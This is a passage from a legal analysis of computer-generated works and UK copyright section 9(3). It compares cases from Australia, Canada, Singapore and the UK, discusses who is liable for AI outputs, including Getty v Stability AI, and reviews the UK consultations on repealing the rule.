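The same court protected a different computer-based compilation later that year. Dynamic Supplies had a chart showing which ink and toner products fitted which printers. MinterEllison's *Copyright, compilations, originality and IceTV* explains that all the information in it came from the company's inventory database. In *Tonnex International Pty Ltd v Dynamic Supplies Pty Ltd* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether an employee had put enough skill, judgement and labour into selecting and arranging that information. It held that the chart had copyright and that Tonnex had infringed it. Unlike Telstra, Dynamic could point to a person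 who had arranged the information.

English judges have been readier to find a human author. Like Acohs's programmers, Mr Mitchell, who wrote the trading software in *THJ v Sheridan*, did not know what each customer would see, but the English courts still treated him as the charts' author. The claims were not identical, because Mitchell relied on the look of his charts while Acohs had dropped its separate claim to layout. But the comparison suggests that Australian claimants lost some protection because their courts took a strict view of human authorship, and that a British court might have given them that protection without section 9(3).

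### Proposals to fill the Australian gap

In 1995, an Australian review committee recommended a rule similar to the UK's to protect computer-generated material. Parliament did not enact it, and the Telstra judges had to apply a 1968 statute. Chief Justice Keane acknowledged that people whose work others had taken might think the result unjust, but said it was for the legislature to decide whether to adopt something like the EU's database right.

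Jani McCutcheon, an Australian copyright scholar, made the fullest case for legislation. She argued that most complex productions now involve software, so a rule that heavy automation prevents authorship could remove copyright from "many, and perhaps most, computer-created productions" (quoted on the Australian legal blog barnoldlaw, 2013). Her second article, *Curing the authorless void*, compares three remedies. Parliament could name an author for computer-generated works, as the UK did. It could put them in the same class as films and sound recordings, which need no author. Or it could create a separate right.

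She preferred the UK approach for works that would be original if they had a human author. She concluded, as quoted in barnoldlaw's *Copyright and Computer Generated Works* (2013), that it supplies exactly what these works lack, and that Australian judges could borrow from cases on films and sound recordings. In Australia, the maker of a film is already the person who undertook the necessary arrangements. She was more cautious about protecting material that is also unoriginal, such as plain lists of facts, because that might do more harm.

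Her proposal depends on separating originality from authorship, which the Australian courts have described as correlatives, so it meets the same objection as section 9(3). Perram J's remark about sorting the listings by hand gives her some support, since he evidently could imagine a directory that lacked only a human author. A statute would have to spell out a test of that kind, as the UK government suggested in 2024, or Australia would import the contradiction in the British rule. Goold, who cites McCutcheon's first article as a sign of Australian interest, advises other countries to think carefully before copying section 9(3).

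McCutcheon also argued that countries with such a rule had suffered "no apparent adverse outcomes". That was true in 2013, but it is weak evidence for the rule. Courts had hardly applied it anywhere, so there had been little chance for good or bad outcomes to appear.

The Australian government returned to the question in October 2025, when it asked its advisory group on copyright and AI to consider clarifying how the law applies to AI-generated material. It did not commit to an arranger rule.

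### Canada

Canada rejected labour alone as a basis for copyright before Australia did. In *CCH Canadian v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), its Supreme Court required an exercise of skill and judgement that is more than purely mechanical. Barry Sookman's *Is there copyright in a directory produced by a computer* (2010), a comment on the Telstra appeal, notes the similarity between the Canadian and Australian approaches.

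Machine-made data can have copyright in Canada. Geophysical Service, a surveying company, collected seismic data off the Canadian coast by sending sound waves into the seabed and recording the echoes. It had to file the data with regulators, who released it after a period of confidentiality, and oil companies copied it. In *Geophysical Service v Encana* (2016), an Alberta judge held that both the raw and the processed data were original because, although instruments had recorded the echoes, people had used skill and judgement to design and run the surveys and process the results. An Australian judge following the Telstra case might have dismissed some of those choices as preparation.

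Geophysical Service lost anyway, because the legislation on oil exploration allowed regulators to release the data and others to copy it. The Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2017.

The same year, the Federal Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on originality in *Toronto Real Estate Board v Commissioner of Competition*. The board ran a database of homes for sale and restricted what its members could show customers online. When the competition authorities objected, the board argued that it was only exercising its copyright. The court found that the board had no copyright in the database, because compiling it was mechanical. Estate agents entered the details, which appeared in the database almost at once. People were involved throughout, but the work lacked the skill and judgement needed for copyright, so a rule treating the arranger as the author would not have saved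 the claim.

The Canadian government consulted on AI and copyright in 2021 and again from October 2023. Both times, the options for AI-generated work included limiting copyright to works by humans, giving authorship to the person who arranged for the work to be made, and creating a new right that doesn't require an author. Canada has not adopted any of them, and the dispute over Sahni's *Suryast* may produce the country's first judgment on a picture made with AI.

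### Singapore

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists Singapore among the countries with a rule like the UK's, but this appears to be a mistake. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has no provision naming an author for computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic works. It uses the arrangements test to identify the maker of a film, which may explain the mistake. Singapore's Parliament rewrote the whole statute that year and added an exception for computational data analysis, so it could have added an arranger rule too.

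The leading case is *Asia Pacific Publishing v Pioneers & Leaders* (2011), between two publishers of horse-racing magazines. Pioneers & Leaders claimed copyright in tables of racing information, with the company itself as author, and won at trial. The Court of Appeal reversed because an author has to be a human being, and Pioneers & Leaders had not identified one. The judges drew on *IceTV* and the Telstra case, and remarked that a highly automated process produces no original work without an identifiable human author.

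Pioneers & Leaders might have succeeded if it had named the employees who compiled the tables and proved what they did. It lost partly because it had too little evidence, unlike Telstra, whose evidence hurt its case by revealing too much.

### Did the missing rule cost anything?

The claimants lost most of these cases, but a rule like section 9(3) would have helped only some of them.

| Material | Why the claim failed | Would an arranger rule have changed the result? |
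|---|---|---|
| Nine's television schedule | The rival took only times and titles | No |
| Telstra's directories | Software did the compiling | Perhaps, if the judges accepted originality without a human |
| Acohs's HTML | A program assembled it | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| Sheets that Acohs transcribed | Staff copied them | No |
| Canadian seismic data | The law on oil exploration allowed copying | No |
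| Toronto property listings | Too little skill and judgement | Probably not |
| Singapore racing tables | No human author identified | Perhaps, but naming the employees might have been enough |

The only loss anyone tried to put in financial terms was Telstra's. International Business Times' *Telstra's Sensis loses exclusivity rights on phone directories publication* forecast that the company would suffer significant losses from the decision. Telstra sold 70 per cent of Sensis in January 2014 for A$454 million, a small fraction of what the business was once thought to be worth. But advertisers were then moving to internet search, and printed directories were also declining in countries that protected them, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall in value, if any, was due to the lost copyright.

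Counting lawsuits does not settle the matter either. Australia's appeal courts dealt with authorship and software four times between 2009 and 2012, while England has had one decision on section 9(3) since 1988. The rule may prevent disputes, but it is more likely that British publishers of data could rely on the database right, which rewards investment. Australia, Canada and Singapore have no such right, so a claimant like Telstra had to rely on copyright. However, the CJEU held in 2004, in a case about British horse-racing lists, that the database right does not cover investment in *creating* data, so Nine might have had trouble protecting its programme times even in Britain.

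Contracts and control over access also make the comparison less clear. Acohs charged subscribers for online access to its sheets, and a firm that keeps its database private can impose terms on everyone it lets in. These terms do not bind a stranger who copies a printed directory, but they may give a business enough protection to keep investing. The Toronto board controlled its listings mainly through its members' obligations, and competition law weakened that control more than the lack of copyright did.

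A fairer test would compare similar places, such as Hong Kong, which has an arranger rule, with Singapore, which does not, or New Zealand, which has one, with Australia, which does not. No known study compares investment within either pair, and it would be hard to separate the effect of one subsection from differences in tax, market size and the rules on training AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the evidence on how copyright as a whole affects AI development and deployment in the UK as "limited and uncertain". Lacking an arranger rule may not reduce investment at all, or may reduce it by too little to detect among the other influences.

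## Owning an output and answering for it

Telstra had no copyright in its telephone directories, but it was still answerable for what it printed in them. If its software had listed a dentist under escort agencies, the dentist could have sued Telstra for defamation even though the directory had no author.

A person can also own a work without being liable for the harm it causes. Section 9 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines "author" only for the copyright Part of the Act. It does not require the arranger to check a work before releasing it or to compensate anyone it injures.

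The arranger of a computer-generated work might own the copyright in it even if the work infringes someone else's copyright. English courts have accepted that an unauthorised arrangement of a song can have its own copyright, although its owner cannot lawfully exploit the arrangement without the songwriter's permission.

### Copying and authorising

Suppose again that a heron reproduces a wildlife photographer's picture almost exactly, and that the design company made it. Under section 16 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, a person infringes by copying the whole or a substantial part of a work without permission, or by authorising somebody else to do so. Copying can be indirect, so it doesn't matter that nobody at either company had seen the photograph, provided the heron derives from it through the model's training. The design company copied the photograph by saving the file,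 and the tea company by printing the boxes. Ignorance is no defence, though it can occasionally spare the copier from paying damages. The photographer can sue the tea company as readily as the design company, even though the arranger is probably the design company.

Under sections 22 to 26 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, people can also be liable for importing infringing copies, dealing in them, or supplying the means to make them, depending on what they knew or had reason to believe. The rule on supplying the means applies to equipment designed or adapted for copying a particular work, which a general image model is not.

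Authorising is harder to define, and it matters for AI because the firm that supplies a system usually isn't the one that enters the request. The leading case is *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided on 12 May 1988, while the Bill containing section 9(3) was still before Parliament. Amstrad sold a cheap stereo with two cassette decks that could copy a tape at high speed. Its advertising told buyers they could copy their favourite cassettes, with a small-print note that some recording needed permission. The record companies argued that Amstrad was authorising its customers to infringe, since everybody knew the second deck was for copying.

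Lord Templeman, who gave the leading speech, held that to authorise an act means to grant, or purport to grant, the right to do it. Amstrad had given its customers the power to copy, but had not claimed to give them the right. It also had no control over its machines once it had sold them. He contrasted this with a 1975 Australian case, in which a university had authorised infringement by putting photocopiers in its library without proper supervision. The university controlled both the machines and the books.

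He was following Whitford J, the judge in the Express Newspapers case. Whitford J had earlier decided *CBS Inc v Ames Records and Tapes Ltd*, which concerned a record library that lent out albums and sold blank tapes at a discount. He held that somebody who "merely enables or possibly assists or even encourages" an act does not authorise it.

Later judges have looked beyond the written terms. In 2010 Kitchin J, who had decided *Nova*, held that the website Newzbin had authorised its paying members to copy films it had indexed. He considered the site's relationship with its members, whether infringement was inevitable, how much control the site kept and whether it had tried to prevent infringement.

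A firm that releases an image model for people to download and run on their own computers looks much like Amstrad. A firm that runs the model on its own servers differs from Amstrad because it keeps control of the machine and can refuse a request. It may also make the copy itself, in which case there is no need to ask whether it authorised one. The design company is more exposed to liability because, by delivering the heron for use on tea boxes, it purported to give the tea company the right to print it. It has therefore both copied the photograph and authorised the tea company's copying.

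Ownership terms could be indirectly relevant here, because a provider that tells users they own their output comes closer to purporting to grant a right than Amstrad did. OpenAI transfers its rights, "if any", and that qualification presumably also helps it resist this argument.

### Getty's watermark

English courts have not yet decided who does the copying when an image generator reproduces somebody's picture. Getty Images brought such a claim against Stability AI, but abandoned it in closing submissions along with its claim about how Stability had trained the model. Joanna Smith J dismissed both claims in a short High Court ruling of 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), and had the order record how they had ended so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on them.

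She did decide who was responsible for the Getty watermarks on some of the pictures. Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, had learned from watermarked photographs and sometimes added a version of the mark to new images, and Getty sued for trade mark infringement. In the main judgment of November 2025, she explained that a defendant "uses" a trade mark only through active behaviour and with direct or indirect control over the act. Creating the technical conditions for somebody else's use and taking a fee isn't enough. On that basis the EU's top court had excused Google for its advertisers' choice of keywords, eBay for its sellers' listings, and Amazon for storing a seller's perfume.

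Stability said it was in the same position because users wrote the prompts and its terms made them wholly responsible for the results. When the judge questioned the claim that users completely controlled the model, Stability's barrister accepted that it was an overstatement. The judge accepted the evidence of an expert witness, Professor Farid, that somebody painting in Adobe Photoshop, as Jones did for Pocket Money, decides every pixel. He said a user of Stable Diffusion chooses the words but "does not have 100% control over what is coming out the other end".

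The judge held Stability responsible for the later versions because it had trained them from scratch, had chosen their training data and could have filtered out the watermarked photographs. She also held it responsible for the earliest versions because it had made them available on its own platforms, where it also filtered the output. She accepted that Stability had less control over people who downloaded the model, since they could alter the code and train it further, but they too had no influence over what the model had already learned. Both sides agreed that no user wants a watermark, because it spoils the picture, so she found it very difficult to see how users could control when one appeared. Terms of service could not change who had control in fact, even if a user had read and remembered them.

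Stability also pointed out that Getty's barrister had accepted, earlier in the case, before the Court of Appeal, that users who prompt the model for child abuse images are the ones who commit the crime. Stability asked why harmless prompts that happen to produce a watermark should be any different. The judge replied that users who prompt for abuse images intend to get them, whereas a watermark can appear when nobody has asked for it. She thought that whether consumers regard themselves as responsible for an image may depend on whether they deliberately sought it.

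The finding is narrow, because SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that the infringements concerned specific and quite limited instances from early versions of the model, all of which Stability has since retired. Control is also part of the trade mark test, and copyright has no identical requirement. Even so, no English court has come closer to choosing between the provider and the user of a generative system. The High Court held the provider responsible for the output, whereas the government thinks the author of an AI-generated picture will usually be the person who entered the prompt.

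One party could therefore own a picture while another is responsible for a mark in it. If a picture of a heron had a garbled Getty watermark across the wing, the provider would be responsible for generating the mark, but the design company would probably own any copyright in the picture. If the tea company then printed its boxes without removing the watermark, the tea company would itself be using the mark.

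The judge refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks, mainly because it wanted to reopen her findings of fact. Simmons & Simmons' *AI and Copyright* notes that Stability could still apply directly to the Court of Appeal. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on its surviving copyright claim, and according to Pinsent Masons that appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026. It concerns whether a model is itself an "infringing copy" of the pictures it was trained on. The judge described this as a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ, and no court had considered it before. The decision will not settle who is liable for a particular output.

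Courts elsewhere in Europe may reach that question sooner. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, liable when its chatbot reproduced song lyrics in reply to simple prompts. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. Neither the Munich ruling nor the adviser's opinion binds English courts.

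### Hong Kong and the contract

Hong Kong has an arranger rule. In a July 2024 consultation paper, its government discussed ownership and liability in separate chapters and did not suggest that the arranger of an AI output should be liable if the output infringes.

The government thought the ordinary law of infringement was broad enough to cover AI. A court would decide from the facts of each case whether the developer, the user or somebody else had copied a work or authorised its copying. The government also noted that providers and users can allocate responsibility in their contracts.

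This approach is flexible, but it leaves the photographer with a lot to prove. The developer holds most of the evidence of what went into the model and why it returned her bird. She has no contract with any of the businesses involved, so their terms cannot stop her from suing, but they also don't establish whom she should sue.

The contracts do matter to the defendants, because they determine who eventually pays. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over their output and to pay any damages, as long as the customers used the built-in safeguards. The photographer would sue the customer, who would pass the claim to Microsoft. The cost would then fall on a firm that can do something about the model's copying. But Microsoft's promise is voluntary, and a smaller provider's customers may have no such protection.

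### The inventions nobody could patent

Copyright law gives a machine's output to the arranger, but patent law has no equivalent rule. In 2018, the year he tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in the United States, Stephen Thaler also applied for two UK patents, on a food container and a flashing light for attracting attention. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents as its owner. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023).

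Lord Kitchin, who had by then moved from the High Court to the Supreme Court, gave the judgment. He assumed, as Thaler said, that DABUS had produced both inventions by itself. The Patents Act 1977 allows a patent to be granted to the inventor or to someone who derives the right from the inventor, and it defines the inventor as the "actual deviser". Lord Kitchin held that this must be a natural person. DABUS was not a person at all, so it was not an inventor and had no right that could pass to Thaler.

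Thaler also argued that whoever owns a thing owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin replied that this doctrine applies to tangible property, and an invention isn't tangible. He added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

A patent version of section 9(3) would have suited Thaler, since he had built, owned and run DABUS. Registered design law has such a provision, so he might have owned the look of the food container even though he could not patent how it worked. Without one, patent law avoids giving a monopoly to somebody who has invented nothing, but it also gives applicants a reason not to mention the machine's role. Copyright law gives owners a similar reason, because they get a longer term if they can name a human author.

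The difference would not matter to someone scalded by the container. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is any business that sold it under its own name or imported it into the UK. The injured person does not have to find out who invented the product or whether it had a human inventor.

### Whose knowledge counts

Sometimes a court has to determine what a person was thinking when a machine acted. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to do so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange.

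Quoine ran the exchange and also used its own program to post prices there. In April 2017 it made an error while changing its systems, and the program stopped posting new prices for ether against bitcoin. The platform then treated two customers who had borrowed to trade as short of funds, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The only offers left came from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, which sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. The price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, around 250 times the going rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

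Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. That defence depends on whether one party knew that the other was mistaken, but nobody at either firm was watching when the trades took place. The majority observed that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always did what their programmers had told them to do. It therefore examined the knowledge of Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written its program, from the time he wrote it until the trades. He had included the 10-bitcoin price to protect B2C2 in case its program lost access to market prices. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit somebody else's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, a retired British judge, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest trader would have realised on seeing such prices, and he thought any such trader would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

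Like Jones and Thaler, Boonen had filled nearly every role himself. He wrote the program, helped to run the firm and knew why the price was there. The majority's method would be much harder to apply to the packaging agent. The engineers who trained its model were not thinking about tea boxes, and the design company could not have predicted what the agent would choose. The trial judge in *Quoine* had already suggested that the law might need to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

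The *Getty* judgment offers a possible substitute, because the judge did not require anyone at Stability to have intended a watermark. The experts agreed that the engineers do not directly control everything an image model does, but indirectly control much of it through the training data. This indirect control was enough to make Stability responsible under trade mark law. It would not show that somebody knew of a mistake, so it could not have decided *Quoine*.

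### The arranger as the person to blame

A legislature that wanted someone to be liable for what autonomous systems do could borrow the wording of section 9(3). It could enact that where an AI system causes harm and no human did the harmful act, the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for that act is liable.

The formula's main attraction is that it points to a person or company that already exists. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage themselves. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), argued against legal personhood for machines, partly because people could use it to shield themselves from liability. An arranger rule avoids that problem. It would probably identify a defendant in most cases, though an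 agent that strays far enough from its instructions may have no arranger.

In *Generating Rembrandt* (2017), the copyright scholar Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid proposed treating an AI system as if it were the employee of whoever uses it, so that the user would own its output and be accountable for it. The idea has a long history in employment law, where a business that profits from its workers' efforts must also pay for the injuries they cause on the job.

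A rule that holds only the arranger responsible works less well when several businesses have profited. For example, the design company's agent might write a booklet of herbal teas for the tea company and recommend an infusion of foxglove leaves, which are poisonous. Under the film cases, the design company is probably the arranger, because it took on the job at its own expense. The rule would therefore not hold the tea company responsible, though it posted the booklet to its customers without reading it. Nor would it hold the developer responsible, even if the developer had known that its model confused foxglove with harmless plants.

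Having a single owner makes sense because a work with six owners is hard to license. But for a customer poisoned after following the booklet, each additional defendant improves her chance of compensation. Existing UK liability rules generally reflect this.

| Rule | Whom it picks out | Why that person | If several qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9(3), on ownership | The arranger | Started the work, ran the project, bore the cost | Probably one owner, or joint owners who collaborated |
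| Copyright infringement | Whoever copied or authorised copying | Did the act, or purported to permit it | Each is liable |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Manufacturer, own-brand seller, importer | Brought the product to market | Each is liable for the whole loss |
| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | Insurer of a self-driving car | Had insured the car | The insurer pays, then recovers from whoever was at fault |

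The arranger test also leaves out most of what a court considers when somebody has been hurt. If Slater had injured a climber by dropping his camera on Everest, a judge would have asked whether he was careless, whether he could have foreseen the injury and who employed him. Knowing that the film was Wimmer's project would not have helped. People who organise and pay for something can often control it, but not always. In *Getty* the users had paid for the service and asked for the pictures, but they could not control the watermarks.

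An expert group that advised the European Commission put control first. In its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, the group saw no need to make machines legal persons. It recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for the operators of certain high-risk systems. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the system's operation. If one business decided how to use the system and another kept it running in the background, the one with more control over the risk should be liable. As under the arranger test, it matters who benefits, but the focus on control would often lead to a different defendant.

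The formula would also encourage parties to claim the arranger's role when an output is valuable and deny it when the output causes harm. A&O Shearman observes that AI developers and users both want to know whether computer-generated content can have copyright and who owns it. Rival claimants help a judge to find the arranger, because each brings evidence of what it did. In a dispute over a valuable heron, the design company would produce its invoices, settings and instructions to the agent. After a poisoning, the same company would say that the agent had acted unexpectedly, the tea company would say that it had only placed an order, and the developer would say that its customers decide what to generate. Stability's barrister similarly argued in *Getty* that all the actions were the user's. The judge rejected that argument, but only after a long trial with expert evidence, which a poisoned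 customer may not be able to afford.

Parliament could respond by presuming that anybody who claims to own an output is also responsible for it. That would stop the design company from claiming to own the booklet while denying responsibility for it, but people rarely claim ownership of the output that does the damage. The company might sue over the booklet's illustrations and never mention the paragraph on foxglove. The presumption would also have to stay with whoever first claimed the copyright, because if liability passed with the copyright, a business could escape it by selling a dangerous work to a company with no assets.

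The Defamation Act 1996 uses the word "author" in a liability rule, but without copyright law's arranger formula. People such as distributors have a defence if they took reasonable care and were not the author, editor or publisher of a statement. The Act defines the author as the statement's "originator", which leaves it unclear who, if anyone, is the author of a libel that a machine composes. However, a claimant usually does not need to identify an author, because a business that publishes the libel commercially is also liable.

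For self-driving cars, Parliament went further, so the injured person does not have to find out who was to blame. The insurer pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. An injured pedestrian knows immediately whom to claim from, whereas the customer who drank the foxglove tea would first have to prove who undertook the arrangements for the booklet.

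## Consultations and the proposal to repeal, 2021 to 2026

Section 9(3) gives the arranger ownership without liability, so the case for it depends on how useful that ownership is. The UK government consulted on this in 2021 and again in 2024, and both times received almost no evidence that anybody used the rule. It kept the rule after the first consultation, and after the second it proposed repeal.

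### Why the rule survived in 2022

The first consultation, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, opened on 29 October 2021 and ran for ten weeks. The government considered keeping the rule, removing it, or replacing it with a new right lasting perhaps five years. It said it did not know how much businesses relied on the rule, or what kinds of work computers were producing without human creativity. So it asked firms what they claimed under the rule, what their licences were worth, and what they did in countries that gave such works no copyright.

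The risk that people might claim to have made computer-generated pictures themselves, to get the longer copyright term for human works, had come up in an earlier call for views, which drew 92 responses according to the UK government. The government did not think this was a substantial problem, and pointed out that the Fraud Act 2006 already punishes people who make false statements for gain.

The 2021 consultation drew 88 written submissions. In the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, the consultation outcome of 28 June 2022, the government said it had no evidence that the rule was harmful. It also said that it could not properly evaluate the options because AI was at an early stage, and that a change might have unintended consequences. Some respondents had said they used the rule, but the government noted in December 2024 that none had given specific evidence.

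Waiting was defensible in June 2022. Image generators were only just reaching the public, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

### The burden of proof changes sides

The second consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It was mainly about whether developers should need permission to train AI models on copyright works, and only eight of its 47 questions concerned computer-generated works. The government's options were to keep the rule, clarify it or remove it, and the short replacement right was no longer among them. Clarifying the rule meant resolving the originality contradiction, either by dropping the originality requirement for these works or by giving it a special meaning.

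The UK government considered whom the rule might encourage. An AI system does not respond to money or recognition. Developers have little to gain, because the copyright in the output probably belongs to their users. Users are the most likely to respond, since a business may be readier to adopt AI if it can own the results, and wider adoption could raise productivity across the economy. But the government knew of no evidence that people used AI more in the UK than in countries without such a rule, which include the United States and most of the EU. It was inclined not to keep the rule as it stood, and said it would prefer to remove it unless respondents supplied sufficient evidence of positive effects.

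In 2022 the government kept the rule because nobody had shown that it was harmful. It later proposed to repeal the rule unless someone produced evidence of its benefits. The evidence was about equally thin both times, so the result depended heavily on which side had to prove its case. Copyright restricts what everyone else may do, which is a good reason to make the rule's supporters justify it. There is also reason for caution, because businesses may have relied on the rule since 1988, though nobody had shown that any had.

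### Counting 11,520 responses

The government received 10,110 responses through an online survey and 1,410 by email. Fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. The table shows the main figures that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in March 2026.

| Figure | Whom it counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 78% against keeping the current rule | Online respondents who answered | Mostly creators and rights holders, many using template answers |
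| 87% thought the law needed more clarity | Those who answered that question online | Supporters of every option could agree |
| 34% answered on how removal would affect their organisation | The department does not say whether this includes emails | About two-thirds gave no answer |
| 41% expected a minor or significant negative effect | Only the 34% | Equal to about 14% of the larger group |

Many responses repeated or built on template letters and survey answers that interested organisations and individuals had circulated. Respondents may have fully agreed with the templates they sent, but a large number of matching answers may contain only one argument, and the percentages partly reflect which organisations were best at reaching their members.

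The respondents were also self-selected, and many took part because of the proposals on AI training. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), 88% of online respondents wanted to require developers to get a licence in all cases, while 3% supported the plan the government then preferred. The 78% figure therefore cannot be taken as the view of the public or of businesses that use AI, though a representative sample might have produced a similar result.

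The 87% who wanted clarity can't be counted as supporters of the reform option either, because several of them used the question to repeat that the government should remove the rule, or that creators should have a share of the rights in anything a model makes after training on their work. Under the second proposal, the photographers whose pictures trained the image model would own part of the tea company's heron. That would be hard to administer when a model has learned from billions of images.

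Of those who answered, 41% expected to lose from repeal, although hardly anybody could show that they used the rule. Some may use it. Others may have misunderstood the term "computer-generated works" and feared for work they had made themselves with AI tools, which repeal would leave protected. Respondents to the earlier call for views on designs had made that mistake, and the department suspected it in at least one of the economic estimates it received this time. The most common written comment on this question was that repeal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

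The department's main finding, that there is minimal evidence of anybody using the rule, does not depend on these percentages. A list of licences from a single firm would have counted against it, however many respondents took the other side. But the finding does depend on which firms replied, and the department accepts that the AI users who replied may not represent all the sectors that use AI. A tea company that prints computer-generated pictures on its boxes, for example, may never have heard of the consultation.

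Few AI companies said much about the rule. OpenAI said that repeal would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". This fits its terms of service, which pass any rights to the user. Since users would lose the copyright, OpenAI's statement is weak evidence about the rule's value.

### The commitment, and what has followed

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed to "continue to monitor the use and impact" of the protection for computer-generated works, but also proposed that, "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", the protection "should be removed".

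Section 9(3) has not yet been repealed, and the department gave no date for doing so. It also did not say how it would monitor a right that has no register, or how much evidence would change its mind. The commitment leaves open what would happen to existing works. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, repealing a statute does not normally take away rights people have already acquired under it. Any copyright in the heron would therefore presumably last its full term unless Parliament decided otherwise, and judges could still be interpreting section 9(3) decades after its repeal.

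Ministers did not treat the matter as urgent. They left computer-generated works out of the four subjects they named for the next phase of work in the UK government's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), the statement that accompanied the report on 18 March. Those subjects were digital replicas of people, labels on AI-generated content, creators' control over their work, and help for independent creators.

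The Lords committee had published its own report twelve days earlier, after hearing from 21 witnesses, and said almost nothing about the rule. A footnote describes section 9(3) as unusual internationally, but none of the committee's 38 conclusions and recommendations deals with it. The committee said that nobody had made the case for "wider reform of UK copyright law", but the passage was about training, so it would be a stretch to read it as support for keeping section 9(3). The committee's concern that AI-generated content is undercutting paid commissions fits better with repeal.

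The government replied to the committee on 15 May. The law firm Berry Smith's summary, *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, says the government has no current plans to amend copyright legislation. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* says the reply largely repeats the March report. In July, Walker Morris' *Creative Industries under threat* (2026) reported that the government had stopped short of immediate legislation. No Bill or draft clause to repeal section 9(3) is known to have appeared since.

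The committee asked for a final decision on AI and copyright within twelve months, which would mean by March 2027. If the government meets that deadline, it would be an obvious time to settle the future of section 9(3) too.

### The case for keeping it

Guadamuz has defended the British approach for years. In 2017 he wrote in the World Intellectual Property Organization's magazine that it seemed the most efficient model, because companies would keep investing if they could expect a return. The better argument for it today is that it provides certainty.

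Under the present rule, the tea company should have copyright in its heron picture whether the employee is the author or only the arranger. The difference affects how long the copyright lasts, but it does not help a rival who copies the picture this year. After repeal, the rival would win if the employee had contributed too little. Every claimant with an AI picture would have to prove enough human contribution, and lawyers disagree about how much is enough.

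Guadamuz describes social media users who say that AI work has no copyright. They would then be right more often, but they would not know which works lacked it.

Repeal would also give people more reason to claim falsely that they made a picture a machine made. Such a claim now gains them only a longer copyright term, but without section 9(3) it would gain them the entire copyright. In 2021 the government pointed to the Fraud Act in answer to this problem, but the Act could be used only if someone discovered the false claim.

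These are good arguments for a rule that works, and Hong Kong kept its copy of section 9(3) partly for similar reasons. They are weaker arguments for the current section, because the contradiction over originality gives the rival another way to dispute the copyright. A reformed section that dealt with originality would provide much more of the certainty its defenders value.

### A short right for investors

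Another answer is to stop treating the arranger as an author. In 2021 the government was considering a right lasting about five years. Some respondents to the second consultation suggested two to ten years, and some wanted the right to work like copyright in a sound recording. Under that model, the tea company could stop a rival from reproducing its actual picture, but not from generating a similar heron or paying somebody to paint one.

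Such a right would not require originality, which would remove the contradiction. Under the 2021 plan, it could also cover the machine-made part of a mixed work, which section 9(3) does not. An illustrator who had an AI system turn her sketch into a painting could hold ordinary copyright in her composition and the short-term right in the rest, so she would no longer risk having weaker rights than somebody who typed a one-line prompt.

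The government said in 2021 that this option would need evidence that protection encourages people to make such works or to invest in AI, and neither consultation produced any. The right would also be awkward to use, because its short term would run from the date of creation, which only the owner might know without a register. Unless Parliament required a substantial investment, as it does for databases, the right would cover every picture anyone generated on a phone.

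### The case for removing it

A novel takes months or years to write but seconds to copy. Without copyright, a rival publisher could sell it for less than one that had to pay the novelist, and fewer people would write novels. The tea company's heron picture cost a few pence. A rival can generate its own for the same price, so copying saves it almost nothing, and the tea company would have made the picture without copyright. If so, the copyright encourages nobody, and everyone who wants to use an image has to find out first whether it has an owner.

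The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adds that the United States and China both attract more investment in AI than the UK without having such a rule. The comparison with the United States is more useful, because some Chinese courts have protected AI pictures under ordinary copyright law, so users in China also have some prospect of protection. In *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun*, the court found that the user had determined certain details of the image through his prompts, and it upheld his claim against somebody who had shared the picture online. Even the American comparison is limited, since investment depends on many other things.

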